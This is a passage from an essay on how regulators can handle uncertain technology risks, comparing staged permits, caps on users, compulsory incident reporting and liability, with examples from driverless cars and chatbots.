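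The two-period example suggests that a fixed standard of proof is the wrong approach. Release is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below one in seven. If a regulator had to be 95% sure of harm before acting, a product with a 50% chance of being harmful would stay on sale, at an expected loss of 2.5 a period. If the seller had to be 95% sure of safety, a product with a 10% chance of being harmful would stay off the market, despite an expected gain of 0.3 a period. The right standard depends on the size of the harm and the benefit, and on whether anyone can withdraw the product.

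Casper and colleagues partly resolve this dilemma by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what a company may do with its product, from process rules, which govern how the company operates, for example by requiring it to assess risks or report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 such measures. In February 2025, only the EU, among the seven governments they compared, required developers to report incidents and to monitor their systems after release.

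The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since anyone who wants strong evidence before a ban should also want rules that produce it. They still disagree about cost and about whether reporting leads to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, it will be because the evidence persuaded lawmakers. But they are a little too quick to call process rules light, because a required risk assessment that takes a year delays a product as much as a one-year ban does.

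### Choosing a tool

**Staged permits** suit products that are hard to withdraw and whose harms are common enough to show up in a small group. A regulator should define each stage by the amount of use rather than by time. In the two-period example, a trial must have at least a one-in-three chance of revealing a case of harm before a clean result justifies release. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 user-years, a stage needs about 40,000 user-years to reach that chance. Six months with 1,000 users would provide only 500 user-years.

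A regulator can also divide stages by type of use. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it can help to bar a new technology from the most dangerous uses until the risk looks lower, while letting companies use it freely elsewhere. For driverless cars, that could mean allowing them on city streets before freeways. Miles driven on city streets are poor evidence about safety on freeways, so the company would need to start with a small number of cars there.

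**Caps on users** suit rare or slow harms, where a small trial is unlikely to settle whether the product is safe and the company knows more than the regulator. In the earlier example, a product with 1 million users doubled in size every year, and 3.5 years of unrestricted growth produced 14.9 million user-years and 149 extra cases of serious harm. Capping growth at 25% a year would reduce the exposure to 5.3 million user-years and the extra cases to 53. If the product were harmless, the cap would deprive people of 9.6 million user-years without preventing any harm, so the regulator should raise it as good evidence of safety arrives.

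Regulators can enforce a cap on users only if they can count them. Waymo's cars, FSD subscriptions and ChatGPT accounts are each run by a single company, which could report the number and stop adding more. After a driverless Cruise taxi and a fire truck collided in 2023, causing injury, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its active fleet (Koopman, 2024). A cap can't work for a chatbot that people download and run on their own computers. Nobody can recall such a chatbot either, so any caution has to come before its release.

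**Compulsory reporting** is most valuable when harm appears only in ordinary use. It also helps alongside every other tool, because it improves the chance of catching a harmful product without exposing more people. In the two-period example, if better reporting raised a 10% trial's chance of catching a harmful product from 30% to 70%, the trial's value would rise from −0.04 to 0.40, the same as that of a full release with withdrawal.

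Reports have to include the amount of use and the software version as well as the harms. IIHS says the current federal data on driverless cars are not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Even complete reports do little good if nobody has the power to act on them.

**Liability** works well when a court can trace the harm to a product and the company that caused it can pay. It also uses the company's own knowledge, because a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to investigate it before anyone else does. A fatal crash in a driverless taxi fits these conditions much better than loneliness that develops gradually in chatbot users.

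A company that wrongly believes its product is safe won't expect to pay damages, so the threat of lawsuits won't slow it down. Where a mistake would be severe and hard to undo, a regulator needs to set a hard limit as well as rely on liability. Liability can also discourage useful products. Gans cites research that found a 35% fall in patents on medical implants after a possible extension of product liability law, though patent counts don't show how many of the missing implants would have been any good.
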